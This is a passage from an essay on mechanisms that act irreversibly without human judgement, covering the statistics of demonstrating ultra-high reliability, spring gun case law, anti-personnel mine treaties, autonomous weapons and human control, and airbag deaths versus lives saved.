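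Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They consider an observer who knows only that a system has run for t hours without failing. With a standard way of representing ignorance, the observer's probability that it will run for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). After 1,000 hours without failure, the probability of another 1,000 is therefore only one in two, and the probability of another million is about one in 1,000.

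These calculations assume that the recorded exposures resemble the ones to come. Tests often do not, because testers draw their cases from the design model. Let u be the share of real exposures that fall outside the design model, a the chance of a wrong firing in a case inside it, and b the chance in a case outside it. Then

p = (1 − u) × a + u × b

Tests drawn from the design model measure only a, the chance of a wrong firing in cases the model covers. A million clean tests would put a below about 3 in a million. But if one real exposure in 10,000 lies outside the model, and the mechanism fires wrongly in half of those, then p, the overall chance of a wrong firing, is at least 50 in a million. That is about 17 times the limit the tests seemed to set, and more tests of the same kind would not reveal the difference. Experience in service is better evidence because it includes cases outside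 the model as often as they really occur, at least until the surroundings change.

### Software that must almost never fail

Two papers published in 1993 applied this reasoning to the software that was taking over critical functions in aircraft and industrial plants. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a flight computer allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure would be about ten billion hours, so testers would on average have to run one computer for 1.14 million years, or 10,000 computers for 114 years, to see one failure.

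Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, then looked for shortcuts. One is to repair the software after each failure and extrapolate the improvement. In an experiment they reanalysed, repairs to a program had reduced its failure rate from 98 per cent of inputs to less than 0.1 per cent. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

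Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to have trouble with the same parts of a problem. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, they found far more coincident errors than independent versions would have produced. Testing can't establish independence at the required level either, because if two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing will most likely show no coincident failures.

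Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that rarely have to decide, because testers can supply inputs much faster than the system would receive them in use. If a system receives one input a month and testers can feed it ten a second, they could reach the one-in-a-billion level in about 16 days. This requires somebody to think of the relevant situations and reproduce them. The Soyuz escape system would not have qualified on either count, since its sensors measured the gyroscope angle continuously and nobody had thought of the half-hour wait on the pad.

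Littlewood and Strigini came to the same conclusion after reviewing other kinds of evidence, such as a development method's past success. If ten projects out of ten have succeeded, and nothing else is known about the method, the chance that the next will succeed is (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), which leaves a 1 in 12 chance of failure. Combining such evidence with test results helps, though not by the several orders of magnitude required. In their view, a system might well be as good as its designers hoped, but nobody would know until it had been in use for a very long time.

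### What researchers have answered since

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited the argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found its basic message still valid. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but this shifted the doubt to the simulation and to the program that checks each answer. They also objected to being credited with a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can demonstrate, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owners can pay for.

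Some researchers have tried to design systems that need less evidence. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler argue for making systems simple enough to verify mathematically. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes structuring a system so that the confidence calculation becomes simple arithmetic. In the best-known version, a complex channel works alongside one so simple that it may have no faults. If the complex channel fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the simple one has any fault, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most 1 in 100,000. This protects against wrong firings only if both channels must agree before the mechanism acts. If either can trigger it alone, as is common where the main fear is a failure to fire, the second channel adds wrong firings of its own.

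A more modest approach is to ask only about the near future. Bishop and colleagues calculate that, with 90 per cent initial confidence that a system has no dangerous fault, a clean record supports about 94 per cent confidence in no mishaps over a further period five times as long as the record. Owners can therefore start with a small fleet and enlarge it as the record grows. This seems to match how cautious operators already behave, but it still relies on the initial 90 per cent, which needs its own justification.

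The estimated risk depends heavily on that initial confidence. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, consider a system whose makers claim a failure probability of one in a billion per demand. Suppose an assessor is 99 per cent sure of the claim and thinks that, if it is wrong, the true figure could be as high as 1 in 1,000. The assessor's upper bound on the risk is then about 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000. That is 10,000 times the claimed figure, and claiming an even lower failure probability would hardly change it. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where safety claims turned out to be badly wrong.

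More cautious assumptions also require more testing. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) compares two assessors who want about 99 per cent confidence that a system will handle its next 46 demands. The first makes a conventional starting assumption and needs to see 4,602 demands without failure. The second commits to only a few features of that assumption, takes the worst case otherwise, and needs 46,861.

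Salako and Zhao (2022) found in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* that a long run without failures can even reduce an assessor's confidence if the tests may be correlated. A system in an easy stretch of conditions will produce a long clean run whether or not it is reliable, so beyond a certain length, the run may be better evidence of the easy conditions than of the system's quality.

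The type of error matters too. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that can override a self-driving car's planned movement. It can intervene needlessly, which is a wrong firing, or do nothing in real danger, which is a failure to fire. Records that count errors without separating the two types can make a system look much better than it is. After a single error, an assessor with such records may conclude that a moderate amount of error-free operation will restore confidence. In one of the paper's examples, an assessor who distinguishes the two types needs about 1,000 times as much, and under weaker starting assumptions no amount is enough.

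### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

The formulas take p as given, but sociologists and political scientists have argued about what makes it high or low in large systems of machines and people. The American sociologist Charles Perrow gave the pessimistic account in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room made it appear closed, because the light showed only that the command to close it had been sent. The operators misunderstood the situation and cut back the emergency cooling.

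Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, small failures can combine in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows the last too quickly or too rigidly for anyone to interrupt. An irreversible automatic mechanism is tightly coupled almost by definition. Perrow thought that adding safety devices may not help, because each one brings new interactions.

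He added that "normal" was not a claim about frequency. Dying is normal, he remarked, though each of us does it only once. The theory is therefore hard to test. It identifies the systems to worry about but gives no value of p, and a plant that runs for 50 years without an accident does not refute it.

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts at Berkeley began to study organisations that seemed to do much better than Perrow's account would suggest, including air traffic control and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. They found that these organisations trained constantly, used overlapping checks, made a habit of reporting mistakes, and let junior people take decisions in an emergency. Such organisations became known as high-reliability organisations. Their record suggests that p depends on people's behaviour as well as the hardware, and that hard work can keep it low.

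The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two views against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of accidents and false warnings involving American nuclear weapons. The case seemed to favour the optimists, since no weapon had ever gone off by accident. Sagan went through military records to see how close the system had come to that.

On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. The alarm rang at other bases in the region, but at Volk Field in Wisconsin a wiring error triggered the order for nuclear-armed interceptors to take off. An officer drove onto the runway and signalled the aircraft to stop. Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile launch from Cuba towards Florida. A test tape simulating such an attack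 had been running just as a satellite came over the horizon.

Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow. Safety arrangements had themselves caused several of the dangers, as at Volk Field, and organisations had often covered up their mistakes instead of learning from them. La Porte replied that Sagan had attacked a straw man, because the Berkeley group had described how some organisations achieve unusual reliability and had never promised that it would last.

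The close calls show that the clean record had made the system look safer than it was. But something stopped the sequence before a detonation in every one of them, and that is evidence too. If historians found 20 comparable close calls, none of which ended in disaster, the chance of such a close call ending in disaster could still be as high as about 15 per cent by the 3/n rule. That is far too high for nuclear weapons, but it falls well short of proving that disaster was bound to happen.

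### A rate and a cost

A defensible form of the principle replaces the word "eventually" with numbers. If a mechanism faces N exposures during its service life, with an average chance p of a wrong firing at each, it will fire wrongly N × p times on average. If each wrong firing causes a loss of C, the expected loss is N × p × C. These averages hold even if the exposures are not independent or the chance of a wrong firing changes over time, as long as p is the average over all N exposures.

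Since nobody knows p exactly, a cautious designer should use the highest value consistent with the evidence. For the 10,000 devices with ten-year lives, suppose that earlier models of the same design ran for 100,000 device-years without a wrong firing. The 3/n rule then gives an upper limit for p of 3 in 100,000 per device-year, so the designer should allow for an average of up to three wrong firings over the new devices' service life. If new surroundings bring cases that the earlier models never met, the designer has to add an estimate for those, which will be partly a guess.

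Irreversibility raises C, the harm from a wrong firing. It also makes p, the probability of a wrong firing, harder to reduce, because engineers who rely on wrong firings to find out what they missed can't undo the harm each one causes.

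## Traps and weapons that act without judgement

Calculating an expected loss means weighing the harm of a wrong firing against whatever the mechanism achieves the rest of the time. For mechanisms built to wound or kill, lawyers have also asked whether anyone may leave the decision to a device at all. They worked out most of their answers by considering spring guns, firearms that go off when somebody trips a wire or opens a door.

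### Spring guns in England

English landowners in the early nineteenth century set spring guns in their woods to protect pheasants and other game from poachers. In *Ilott v. Wilkes* (1820), a man gathering nuts in a wood trod on a hidden wire, and a spring gun wounded him. The Court of King's Bench refused him damages because he had known there were guns in the wood. One of the judges, Holroyd, reasoned that a trespasser who has notice of the guns is the one who fires them.

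Bohlen and Burns (1926), in *The Privilege to Protect Property by Dangerous Barriers and Mechanical Devices*, reject this argument from consent. The same court conceded that an owner who sees a trespasser may not shoot him merely because the owner has warned that he will. A trespasser who risks a hidden wire hopes to miss it, just as one who defies an armed owner hopes the owner will relent, and neither has consented to the injury.

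The decision caused strong protest, and in 1827 Parliament debated a ban on spring guns. According to Hansard's report of the Commons debate of 23 March, the bill's sponsor, Charles Tennyson, said that the victim had been innocent in every recent accident that he knew of. Robert Peel, the Home Secretary, feared that a ban would encourage crime, but he voted for it because the guns mostly hit innocent people or the gamekeepers who had set them. Charles Barclay, who used spring guns, said he had never known one to wound a poacher, though poachers frequented woods where guns were set. The first person to trip one of his wires was his under-keeper, who was chasing a woodcock. The man lay still, expecting to die, because he did not know that Barclay always had the shot removed from the guns.

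According to Hansard's report of the Lords debate of 4 April 1827, Lord Suffield estimated that nine in ten victims, and perhaps ninety-nine in a hundred, were innocent. He also described a gentleman who had shot his own father with a gun set in a garden.

These figures are politicians' impressions. Even if they were right, they would not show that the guns failed to deter poachers, because those who stayed away are not counted among the victims. If guns kept out 100 poachers and hit ten people, nine of them innocent, Suffield's ratio would be correct, but the guns would still have worked as a deterrent. Lord Wharncliffe said in the same debate that poachers had murdered one of his keepers before he used spring guns, and that he had had no fights since. Sir John Shelley claimed that he deterred poachers by putting up a warning board without setting any guns.

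In the debate recorded in Hansard's *Spring Guns Bill*, Lord Ellenborough argued that the purpose of spring guns was to deter thieves by frightening them, and that hitting an innocent man achieved this as completely as hitting a guilty one. By that standard, hardly any firing would count as wrong. Most people would conclude that the purpose must include some limit on whom the gun may hit.

The Lords extended the spring guns bill from woods to every place except dwelling houses, then passed it by 28 votes to 19. The Commons limited the exception to the hours between sunset and sunrise. According to Hansard's report for 17 May 1827, they also voted 40 to 23 against a second exception, for walled gardens with a warning notice. Peel had defended the market gardeners around London, who had valuable crops and hardly any police. Stephen Lushington replied that they could afford watchmen. He also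 said that a friend had ordered his gardener to load a spring gun with powder only, but the gardener disobeyed and the gun killed a man.

The exception for houses at night reduces the number of innocent people who encounter the gun, without improving the gun itself, by restricting it to a time and place in which most people who enter uninvited are dangerous. Parliament kept the exception when it re-enacted the ban in Section 31 of the Offences against the Person Act 1861. That section also makes it a crime for a new occupier to knowingly leave in place a trap that somebody else set, which covers at least some of the traps that remain after their owners have lost interest in them.

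*Bird v. Holbrook* reached the courts in 1828, but the accident happened before the statute was passed. Holbrook grew valuable tulips in a walled garden near Bristol, and thieves had taken flowers and roots worth more than £20. He set a spring gun, put up no notice, and asked an acquaintance not to mention it so that the thief would not escape detection. A neighbour's peahen then flew into the garden. Bird, who was nineteen, offered to fetch it, called out from the top of the wall, got no answer and climbed down. The gun wounded him above the knee, and he won damages. Because a hidden gun deters nobody, Chief Justice Best, who had also sat in *Ilott v. Wilkes*, treated the lack of notice as evidence that Holbrook had meant to injure trespassers.

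Courts then had the kind of trouble Hart described in applying the statute itself. It covers a spring gun, a man trap or any "other engine" likely to kill or seriously injure. Ellenborough had complained in 1827 that "engine" might include spikes and fences. In *R v Munks* (1964), judges decided that it did not include a live electric wire that a man had hung at a French window to keep out his wife. Nigel Cockburn later rigged a spiked steel plate to swing down on anyone who opened his shed. An army officer on a lawful search opened it, and he escaped a much worse injury only because he raised an arm in front of his face. Cockburn's lawyers argued that the plate was not an engine because only gravity moved it. In *R v Cockburn* (2008), the Court of Appeal disagreed and upheld his conviction.

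### Katko and Ceballos

American courts never fully accepted *Ilott v. Wilkes*. Their best-known decision on spring guns, the Supreme Court of Iowa's *Katko v. Briney* (1971), concerned an empty farmhouse that Bertha Briney had inherited. Intruders had been breaking in for about ten years. She and her husband Edward boarded up the windows and posted signs, and he testified that he had complained repeatedly to two sheriffs. On 11 June 1967 they tied a shotgun to an iron bed and ran a wire from the trigger to the bedroom door, but posted no warning of the gun. Edward first aimed it at stomach height, then lowered it to the legs at Bertha's suggestion.

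Five weeks later Marvin Katko, a petrol station attendant, broke in with a friend to look for old bottles and fruit jars. He opened the bedroom door, and the blast tore away much of his lower leg. He spent 40 days in hospital and was left with a permanent deformity. He pleaded guilty to a minor theft and paid a $50 fine. When he sued the Brineys, a jury awarded him $20,000 in compensation and $10,000 in punitive damages.

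The Iowa court upheld the award with one dissent. It held that an owner may not protect an unoccupied building against trespassers and thieves with a device likely to kill or seriously injure, because human life and limb are worth more than property. The judges did not decide whether punitive damages were proper, because the Brineys' lawyers had not objected to them at trial. The jury's verdict had already caused a public outcry in Iowa. Nebraska had passed a law in 1969 that protected people who defended their property "by any means necessary", and legislators in Iowa narrowly defeated a bill modelled on it.

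Three years later, a criminal court faced the same issue. Don Ceballos lived alone above his garage in San Anselmo, California. Somebody had stolen his tools, and in May 1970 he found marks where somebody had tried to force the garage doors. He mounted a loaded .22 pistol inside, aimed at the centre of the doors and wired to fire when one of them opened. Two days later, while he was out, two unarmed boys aged fifteen and sixteen came back to try again. When Stephen, the older boy, removed the lock with a crowbar and pulled the door, the pistol shot him in the face. He survived, and testified that he had been after musical equipment to sell but had not been sure he would steal anything.

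A jury convicted Ceballos of assault with a deadly weapon, and the judge put him on probation. In *People v. Ceballos* (1974), all seven judges of the Supreme Court of California upheld the conviction.

### Why the courts objected

The California judges called such devices "without mercy or discretion" and listed the people who might open the wrong door, including children, firefighters and police officers. The Iowa court cited a Virginia case in which a spring gun killed a policeman who opened the unlocked front door of a shoe repair shop. This objection is about how often the device errs, so it weakens if somebody builds a more accurate trigger. *Landmarks: the Spring Shotgun Case, and What it Tells Us About Security Robots* (Meyerowitz, 2019) discusses *Katko* with security robots in mind, and a robot with a camera might well tell a uniformed officer from a burglar with a crowbar.

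A separate objection to spring guns is that an owner who was present might have seen a reason not to shoot. Ceballos might have opened the door, seen two boys and shouted. Suppose a watchman reasonably but wrongly takes a visitor for a dangerous burglar and shoots. The law excuses him and his employer, but if a spring gun shoots the same visitor in the same circumstances, the owner is liable. Bohlen and Burns defend this apparent oddity, following *State v. Green*, a South Carolina decision of 1921. A watchman is excused only if he actually believes that he is in danger, and unless the appearances would deceive anyone, there is some chance that a person on the spot will see the truth. Even if only one watchman in five would have seen it, a spring gun removes that chance of the visitor being spared.

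The judges also relied on the principle that an owner may not do through a device what he could not lawfully do in person. Edward Briney could not lawfully have shot a man for stealing fruit jars, so the shotgun he wired to a doorknob would have been unlawful even if it could have identified thieves without error.

Bohlen and Burns doubt that the common law contains this principle as a general rule. An owner may put broken glass on a wall or barbed wire along a boundary, even though either can cut a harmless trespasser whom the owner would have no right to cut by hand. Courts allow this because the injuries are slight, people expect such barriers, and nobody can patrol a long boundary all day. The principle's force therefore depends a good deal on how severe the injury is, and the law tolerates a fair amount of indiscriminate automatic injury when the wounds will heal.

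### The rule that Ceballos rejected

If an owner may not use a device to do what would be unlawful in person, it seems to follow that he may use one to do anything he could lawfully do himself. Many American courts had accepted this and excused the owner if the victim turned out to be someone he could lawfully have shot had he been there.

In *United States v. Gilliam*, William Gilliam had set a spring gun in his goose house in the District of Columbia, and it killed a man named Payne who was trying to get in at night. Gilliam's lawyer claimed a right to kill any felon in the act. The judge refused to go that far, because it would give property more protection than the law gives a person's body. But he treated burglary differently, because the law presumed that a burglar put lives in danger. The goose house stood no more than 60 feet from the family's home, inside the same fence. The judge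 told the jury that if it was part of the home, and Payne had broken in at night to steal geese, Payne was a burglar and they must acquit Gilliam. He also let them hear evidence that Payne was a known thief, to help show what he had intended. The jury acquitted Gilliam, but the facts that might have justified the shot were examined only after the gun had fired.

Ceballos relied on this rule, and the California judges gave two reasons against him. One was that he would have lost even under the rule, because nobody was home and the break-in threatened no one's life. Calling it a burglary did not change this, since modern burglary statutes are so broad that they cover a shoplifter who enters a store intending to steal.

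The judges' other reason applies to every such device. They said that under the older rule, liability "depends upon fortuitous results". A man who sets a trap gun does everything he will do before anyone arrives. He has committed no crime if a murderer opens the door, but he may go to prison if a firefighter does, though he acted the same way in both cases and could not have known who would come. People ought to be able to know in advance what the criminal law allows, and under this rule they could not. The judges confined their ruling to criminal cases, and the older rule makes more sense in a civil suit. There the owner must pay damages if the gun shoots someone he had no right to shoot, so he has to weigh that risk before setting it. Damages do little for the firefighter, and they don't deter an owner who is too poor to pay them or too sure of himself to expect a mistake.

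Results often matter in criminal law. A driver who kills somebody faces a worse charge than an equally careless driver who was lucky. But the lucky driver has still committed an offence, whereas the older rule would clear the trap-setter completely.

Prosecutors still bring such cases. *Illinois Man Convicted Of First Degree Murder In Use Of Spring Gun in Shed*, by the law professor Turley, describes how William Wasmund wired a shotgun to a shed door after several thefts. The gun killed a neighbour in 2018, and a jury convicted Wasmund of murder although he had posted signs telling people to keep out.

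### The case for allowing some spring guns

Justice Larson, who dissented in *Katko*, thought the jury should have had to decide what the Brineys intended. Both had said they meant only to frighten intruders, and he did not want the owner of a device that injures somebody to be liable regardless of the device's purpose. He also objected to giving a burglar punitive damages. His argument about intent is weaker on these facts than in principle, because Edward Briney had aimed a loaded shotgun at the height of a man's legs and admitted he wanted it to be a surprise.

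*Killing or Wounding to Protect a Property Interest* (Posner, 1971) uses economics to analyse *Bird v. Holbrook* as a conflict between two useful activities, growing tulips and keeping peahens. There were hardly any police, so a spring gun may have been the cheapest way to protect the tulips. But spring guns also make it dangerous to retrieve a stray bird, so people who keep birds must spend more on fencing them in. Posner, a law professor who later became a federal judge, argued that courts should choose the rule that maximises the combined value of the two activities, minus the cost of injuries and precautions. He doubted that either banning spring guns completely or always allowing them would do that. He preferred to ask whether the gun was reasonable in the circumstances, based on factors such as the value of the property, the quality of the police, the warning given and the price of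 other protection.

This is the same kind of calculation as an expected loss, and it counts the thefts that guns prevent, which an argument based only on victims leaves out. By this test, the Brineys were probably still wrong, because they risked a stranger's life for old furniture and gave no warning. But the test relies on an estimate by the owner, who is angry, knows little about who else might come to the door, and will not bear the injury. A court can correct the estimate only after somebody has opened the door. A ban with a few plain exceptions, like the one of 1827, rules out some worthwhile guns, but it does not depend on owners' estimates.

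### Anti-personnel mines

The objection based on what the owner could lawfully do in person largely does not apply on a battlefield, because soldiers may shoot enemy soldiers on sight, without waiting for a threat. The remaining objections to a mine are that it cannot identify whom it is killing and that nobody is there to notice.

An anti-personnel mine is a small explosive charge that a person sets off by stepping on it, touching it or tripping a wire. Many common types need a load of only about ten kilograms, so a child can set them off. Mines also keep working after the war they were laid for has ended. *Landmine Monitor*, a yearly survey by campaigners for a ban, counted more than 6,000 people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives in 2024. About nine in ten of those whose status was known were civilians, much the same share as in Lord Suffield's guess about spring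 guns.

The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, signed in Ottawa in 1997, prohibits its members from using, making, stockpiling or transferring anti-personnel mines. Members must destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined ground within ten, though they can ask for more time to clear it. The treaty defines an anti-personnel mine as one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". It therefore bans a directional charge on a tripwire but allows a soldier to fire the same charge by hand after looking at the target. It doesn't cover mines that only a vehicle can set off. More than 160 states joined, but the United States, Russia and China never did.

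Limiting how long mines work addresses part of the objection. The 1996 protocol on mines to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons requires anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days, with at most one in ten failing to do so. Each mine must also have a back-up, usually a battery that runs down, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. If an army scatters 100,000 such mines, up to 10,000 may remain after 30 days, and up to 100 may still work after 120 days.

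The time limit greatly reduces the number of people who will ever walk near a working mine, but a mine still explodes if a farmer steps on it in the first week. Since nobody can tell the 100 live mines from the thousands of dead ones by looking, clearance teams have to treat them all as live. The Ottawa treaty makes no exception for self-deactivating mines.

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland together recommended that their countries leave the treaty. Two weeks later Finland announced that it intended to leave too. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February. The ministers said that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown considerably, and that their forces needed the freedom to use whatever might help defend the alliance's eastern flank. They also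 wanted to show that their countries would do everything necessary to defend themselves. Finland, which shares a border of about 1,300 kilometres with Russia, gave similar reasons. All five countries remain bound by the 1996 protocol, and they promised to keep to the law of war and protect civilians.

In July 2025 Ukraine, which is fighting an army that lays mines on an enormous scale, announced that it was suspending its membership of the Mine Ban Treaty. It chose suspension because the treaty does not let a state complete a withdrawal during a war. Other members objected that the treaty has no provision for suspension.

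The withdrawing states are in effect arguing that a failure to fire could do far more harm than the mines would, if a thinly held border gives way because nothing slowed the attackers. The evidence that anti-personnel mines in particular would prevent this is mixed. A 1996 study for the International Committee of the Red Cross found little sign that such mines had decided any of the 26 conflicts it examined. Russian minefields did help to stop Ukraine's offensive in the summer of 2023, but they combined anti-personnel mines with the anti-vehicle kind that the treaty permits. A government that fears invasion may reasonably not want to wait for better evidence. It can reduce the number of civilians its mines kill by storing them until an attack, recording where it lays them and using types that expire, though all of this is harder for a retreating army than for a defence ministry in peacetime.

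### Weapons that choose their targets

Once someone has activated it, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Red Cross counts mines as a rudimentary form. More elaborate ones have existed for decades. The Israeli Harpy, for example, is a small aircraft that circles over an area until it detects a radar transmitter and then dives into it. Its trigger is a fairly good stand-in for an enemy air-defence battery, because few civilians own anything that transmits like one. A good trigger is much harder to find for people, because whether a soldier may shoot someone can depend on whether that person is surrendering, is too badly wounded to fight, or is a farmer carrying a rifle to guard his sheep.

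The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued since the 2000s that machines could nevertheless do this better than soldiers. A robot has no life to protect, so its commanders can have it hold fire until the target is certain, whereas a frightened soldier may shoot before being sure. It does not act out of revenge, it can combine more sensors than a person can, and it could record what the humans around it do. Arkin cites a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect, and about a tenth admitted to having mistreated them or needlessly damaged their property. He argues that machines could make fewer unlawful attacks than people do, not that they would be perfect. People have made terrible mistakes when the decision was entirely theirs, as when the crew of the USS *Vincennes*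 shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

This is the best argument for autonomous weapons, and it has become stronger as image recognition has improved. Whether it succeeds depends on how often a weapon meets situations its designers did not foresee. Suppose, using invented figures, that soldiers wrongly attack in 2 per cent of ordinary encounters and 10 per cent of unforeseen ones, while a machine does so in 0.5 per cent of ordinary encounters and 50 per cent of unforeseen ones. If one encounter in 100 is unforeseen, the machine's error rate is about 1 per cent and the soldiers' about 2.1 per cent. If one in ten is unforeseen, the machine's is about 5.5 per cent and the soldiers' 2.8 per cent. The two rates are equal when about one encounter in 28 is unforeseen.

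In a war the enemy can change that number. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about military technology, describes in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) a test in which engineers spent days training a detection system on marines walking about. They then challenged the marines to approach it undetected. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box, one dressed up as a fir tree, and the system detected none of the eight who tried. Errors like these would keep a weapon from firing, but an enemy who can work out what a weapon identifies as a soldier can also make it misidentify a school bus as one.

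Another of Scharre's stories bears on the word "mercy" in *Ceballos*. In 2004 his team was hiding on a ridge near Afghanistan's border with Pakistan when a girl of five or six walked round them with some goats. She was reporting their position by radio. Scharre reads the law of war as allowing them to shoot her because she was acting as a scout, and a machine that followed that law exactly would have done so. None of his team even considered it. Now that the case is known, programmers could tell a machine never to fire at small children.

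### Human control and the UN talks

Most governments say that people should keep control over such weapons, but they disagree about what that requires. The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, meaning that a person should know enough about each attack to judge it. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed in 2018 that a system is under meaningful human control if its behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons and at least one person involved understands what it can do and is answerable for the result.

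US Department of Defense policy requires instead that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have explained that a person need not approve each shot. A commander who decides where, when and why to switch on a weapon may be exercising enough judgement. This is sensible for a system that shoots down incoming missiles at sea. But Edward Briney also exercised judgement when he lowered the barrel of his spring gun to aim at an intruder's legs instead of the stomach. He did so five weeks before Katko opened the door, without knowing who would be shot.

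The Red Cross would restrict the conditions in which autonomous weapons are used instead of defining how much control humans must have over them. It wants states to ban those that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. It would allow the rest only against targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, and only where no civilians are present. It would also limit how long and how widely they operate, and require that a person be able to step in and switch them off. Like the English statute of 1827, this approach relies on time and place more than on the quality of the trigger. China has proposed banning only a much narrower class of weapons, defined by features that include the inability of anyone to intervene at any stage or to stop the weapon once it has started. Hardly any army would want a weapon like that, so countries that joined the ban would give up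 very little.

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also contains the protocol on mines. A group of government experts had a mandate to draft elements of an agreement and report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The mandate left open whether the agreement should be binding. The group's drafts use the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is broad enough to fit both the American position and the campaigners'. In September 2025, 42 states said the draft was good enough to start negotiations. That December, the UN General Assembly voted 164 to 6 to call for the work to be finished, with the United States and Russia voting against.

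No treaty on autonomous weapons is in force at the end of 2026, the year by which the UN Secretary-General had asked for a binding one. The experts work by consensus, so either of the two large military powers that voted against the resolution could block a text alone. A new protocol would also bind no state until twenty had accepted it.

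## Safety devices that save many people and kill a few

Unlike spring guns and mines, safety devices are meant to prevent injuries. A few of them kill people too, but banning those would often cause more deaths than it prevented. Their designers have to decide how readily a device should act when acting unnecessarily and failing to act when needed can both be fatal.

### The threshold for firing

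Suppose that a device takes a reading, and that a real emergency lies behind such readings with probability q. Let C be the cost of a wrong firing and L the cost of a failure to fire. A device that fires on this reading makes a mistake with probability 1 − q, so its expected loss is (1 − q) × C. A device that does nothing has an expected loss of q × L. Firing is the better choice when

(1 − q) × C < q × L

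which is the same as

q > C / (C + L)

If failing to fire in an emergency is as bad as firing when there is none, the device should fire whenever an emergency is more likely than not. If failing to fire is 99 times as bad as a wrong firing, a 1 per cent chance of an emergency is enough. If a wrong firing is 99 times as bad, the chance has to exceed 99 per cent.

People can easily overestimate q when emergencies are rare. Suppose one check in 10,000 coincides with a real emergency, and the device detects 99 per cent of emergencies and gives a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of the other checks. A million checks then include 100 emergencies, of which the device detects 99, and 999,900 other checks, which produce about 1,000 false alarms. Only about 9 per cent of the alarms are real. By the threshold rule, the device should act on an alarm only if failing to act in an emergency is more than about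 ten times as bad as acting on a false alarm. Better detection would hardly change the share of alarms that are real, because the device already detects nearly every emergency. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01 per cent would raise that share to about 50 per cent.

Suppose a stricter limit reduces wrong firings in a million checks from 1,000 to 100, but also lowers detection from 99 to 90 per cent, so that the device misses ten emergencies instead of one. The stricter limit avoids 900 wrong firings but misses nine more emergencies, so it is better unless a missed emergency is more than 100 times as bad as a wrong firing. No limit can eliminate both errors as long as some harmless events produce the same readings as some emergencies.

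### Airbags and the people too close to them

An airbag has to inflate faster than a person could decide to inflate it. Kahane (2006), in *An Evaluation of the 1998-1999 Redesign of Frontal Air Bags*, describes a car hitting a solid barrier at 30 miles per hour. For about 50 milliseconds, the people inside stay in their seats while the front of the car crumples. Over the next 50 to 75 milliseconds, the cabin comes to a stop, and anyone without a seat belt keeps moving at nearly 30 miles per hour into the steering wheel or dashboard. The bag must burst through its cover and fill before they get there, so the gas enters at high pressure. The danger is greatest for anyone within two or three inches of the cover when the bag bursts out.

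American rules made the early bags especially forceful. Only 14 per cent of drivers wore seat belts in 1983, so the car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), wanted bags that would also protect people without belts. Manufacturers had to crash cars into a barrier at 30 miles per hour with unbelted dummies in the front seats. Braver, McCartt and colleagues (2010) note in *Front Air Bag Nondeployments in Frontal Crashes* that the dummies had the build of an average man.

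By 1 January 2009, investigators had confirmed that airbags had killed 296 people, including 191 children, 92 adult drivers and 13 adult passengers, according to NHTSA's *Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2009). NHTSA estimated that airbags had saved 28,244 lives by the same date, or about 95 for every person they killed. Investigators examined each of the 296 deaths individually, whereas NHTSA calculated the lives saved from a statistical finding that airbags reduce the risk of death by about 11 per cent across all crashes. But the estimate would have to be nearly a hundred times too high for airbags to have killed more people than they saved. In 2017 alone, airbags saved an estimated 2,790 people, according to NHTSA's *Lives Saved in 2017 by Restraint Use and Minimum-Drinking-Age Laws* (2019).

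Investigators counted a death only if the person should have survived the crash, which in practice meant the car's speed had changed by less than 25 miles per hour. Many of the crashes were much milder. In September 1995, a five-month-old girl in California was in a rear-facing child seat in the front of a Toyota Camry, with the belts correctly fastened. The driver braked, and the crash changed the car's speed by less than 10 miles per hour. The airbag struck the back of the child seat and fractured her skull.

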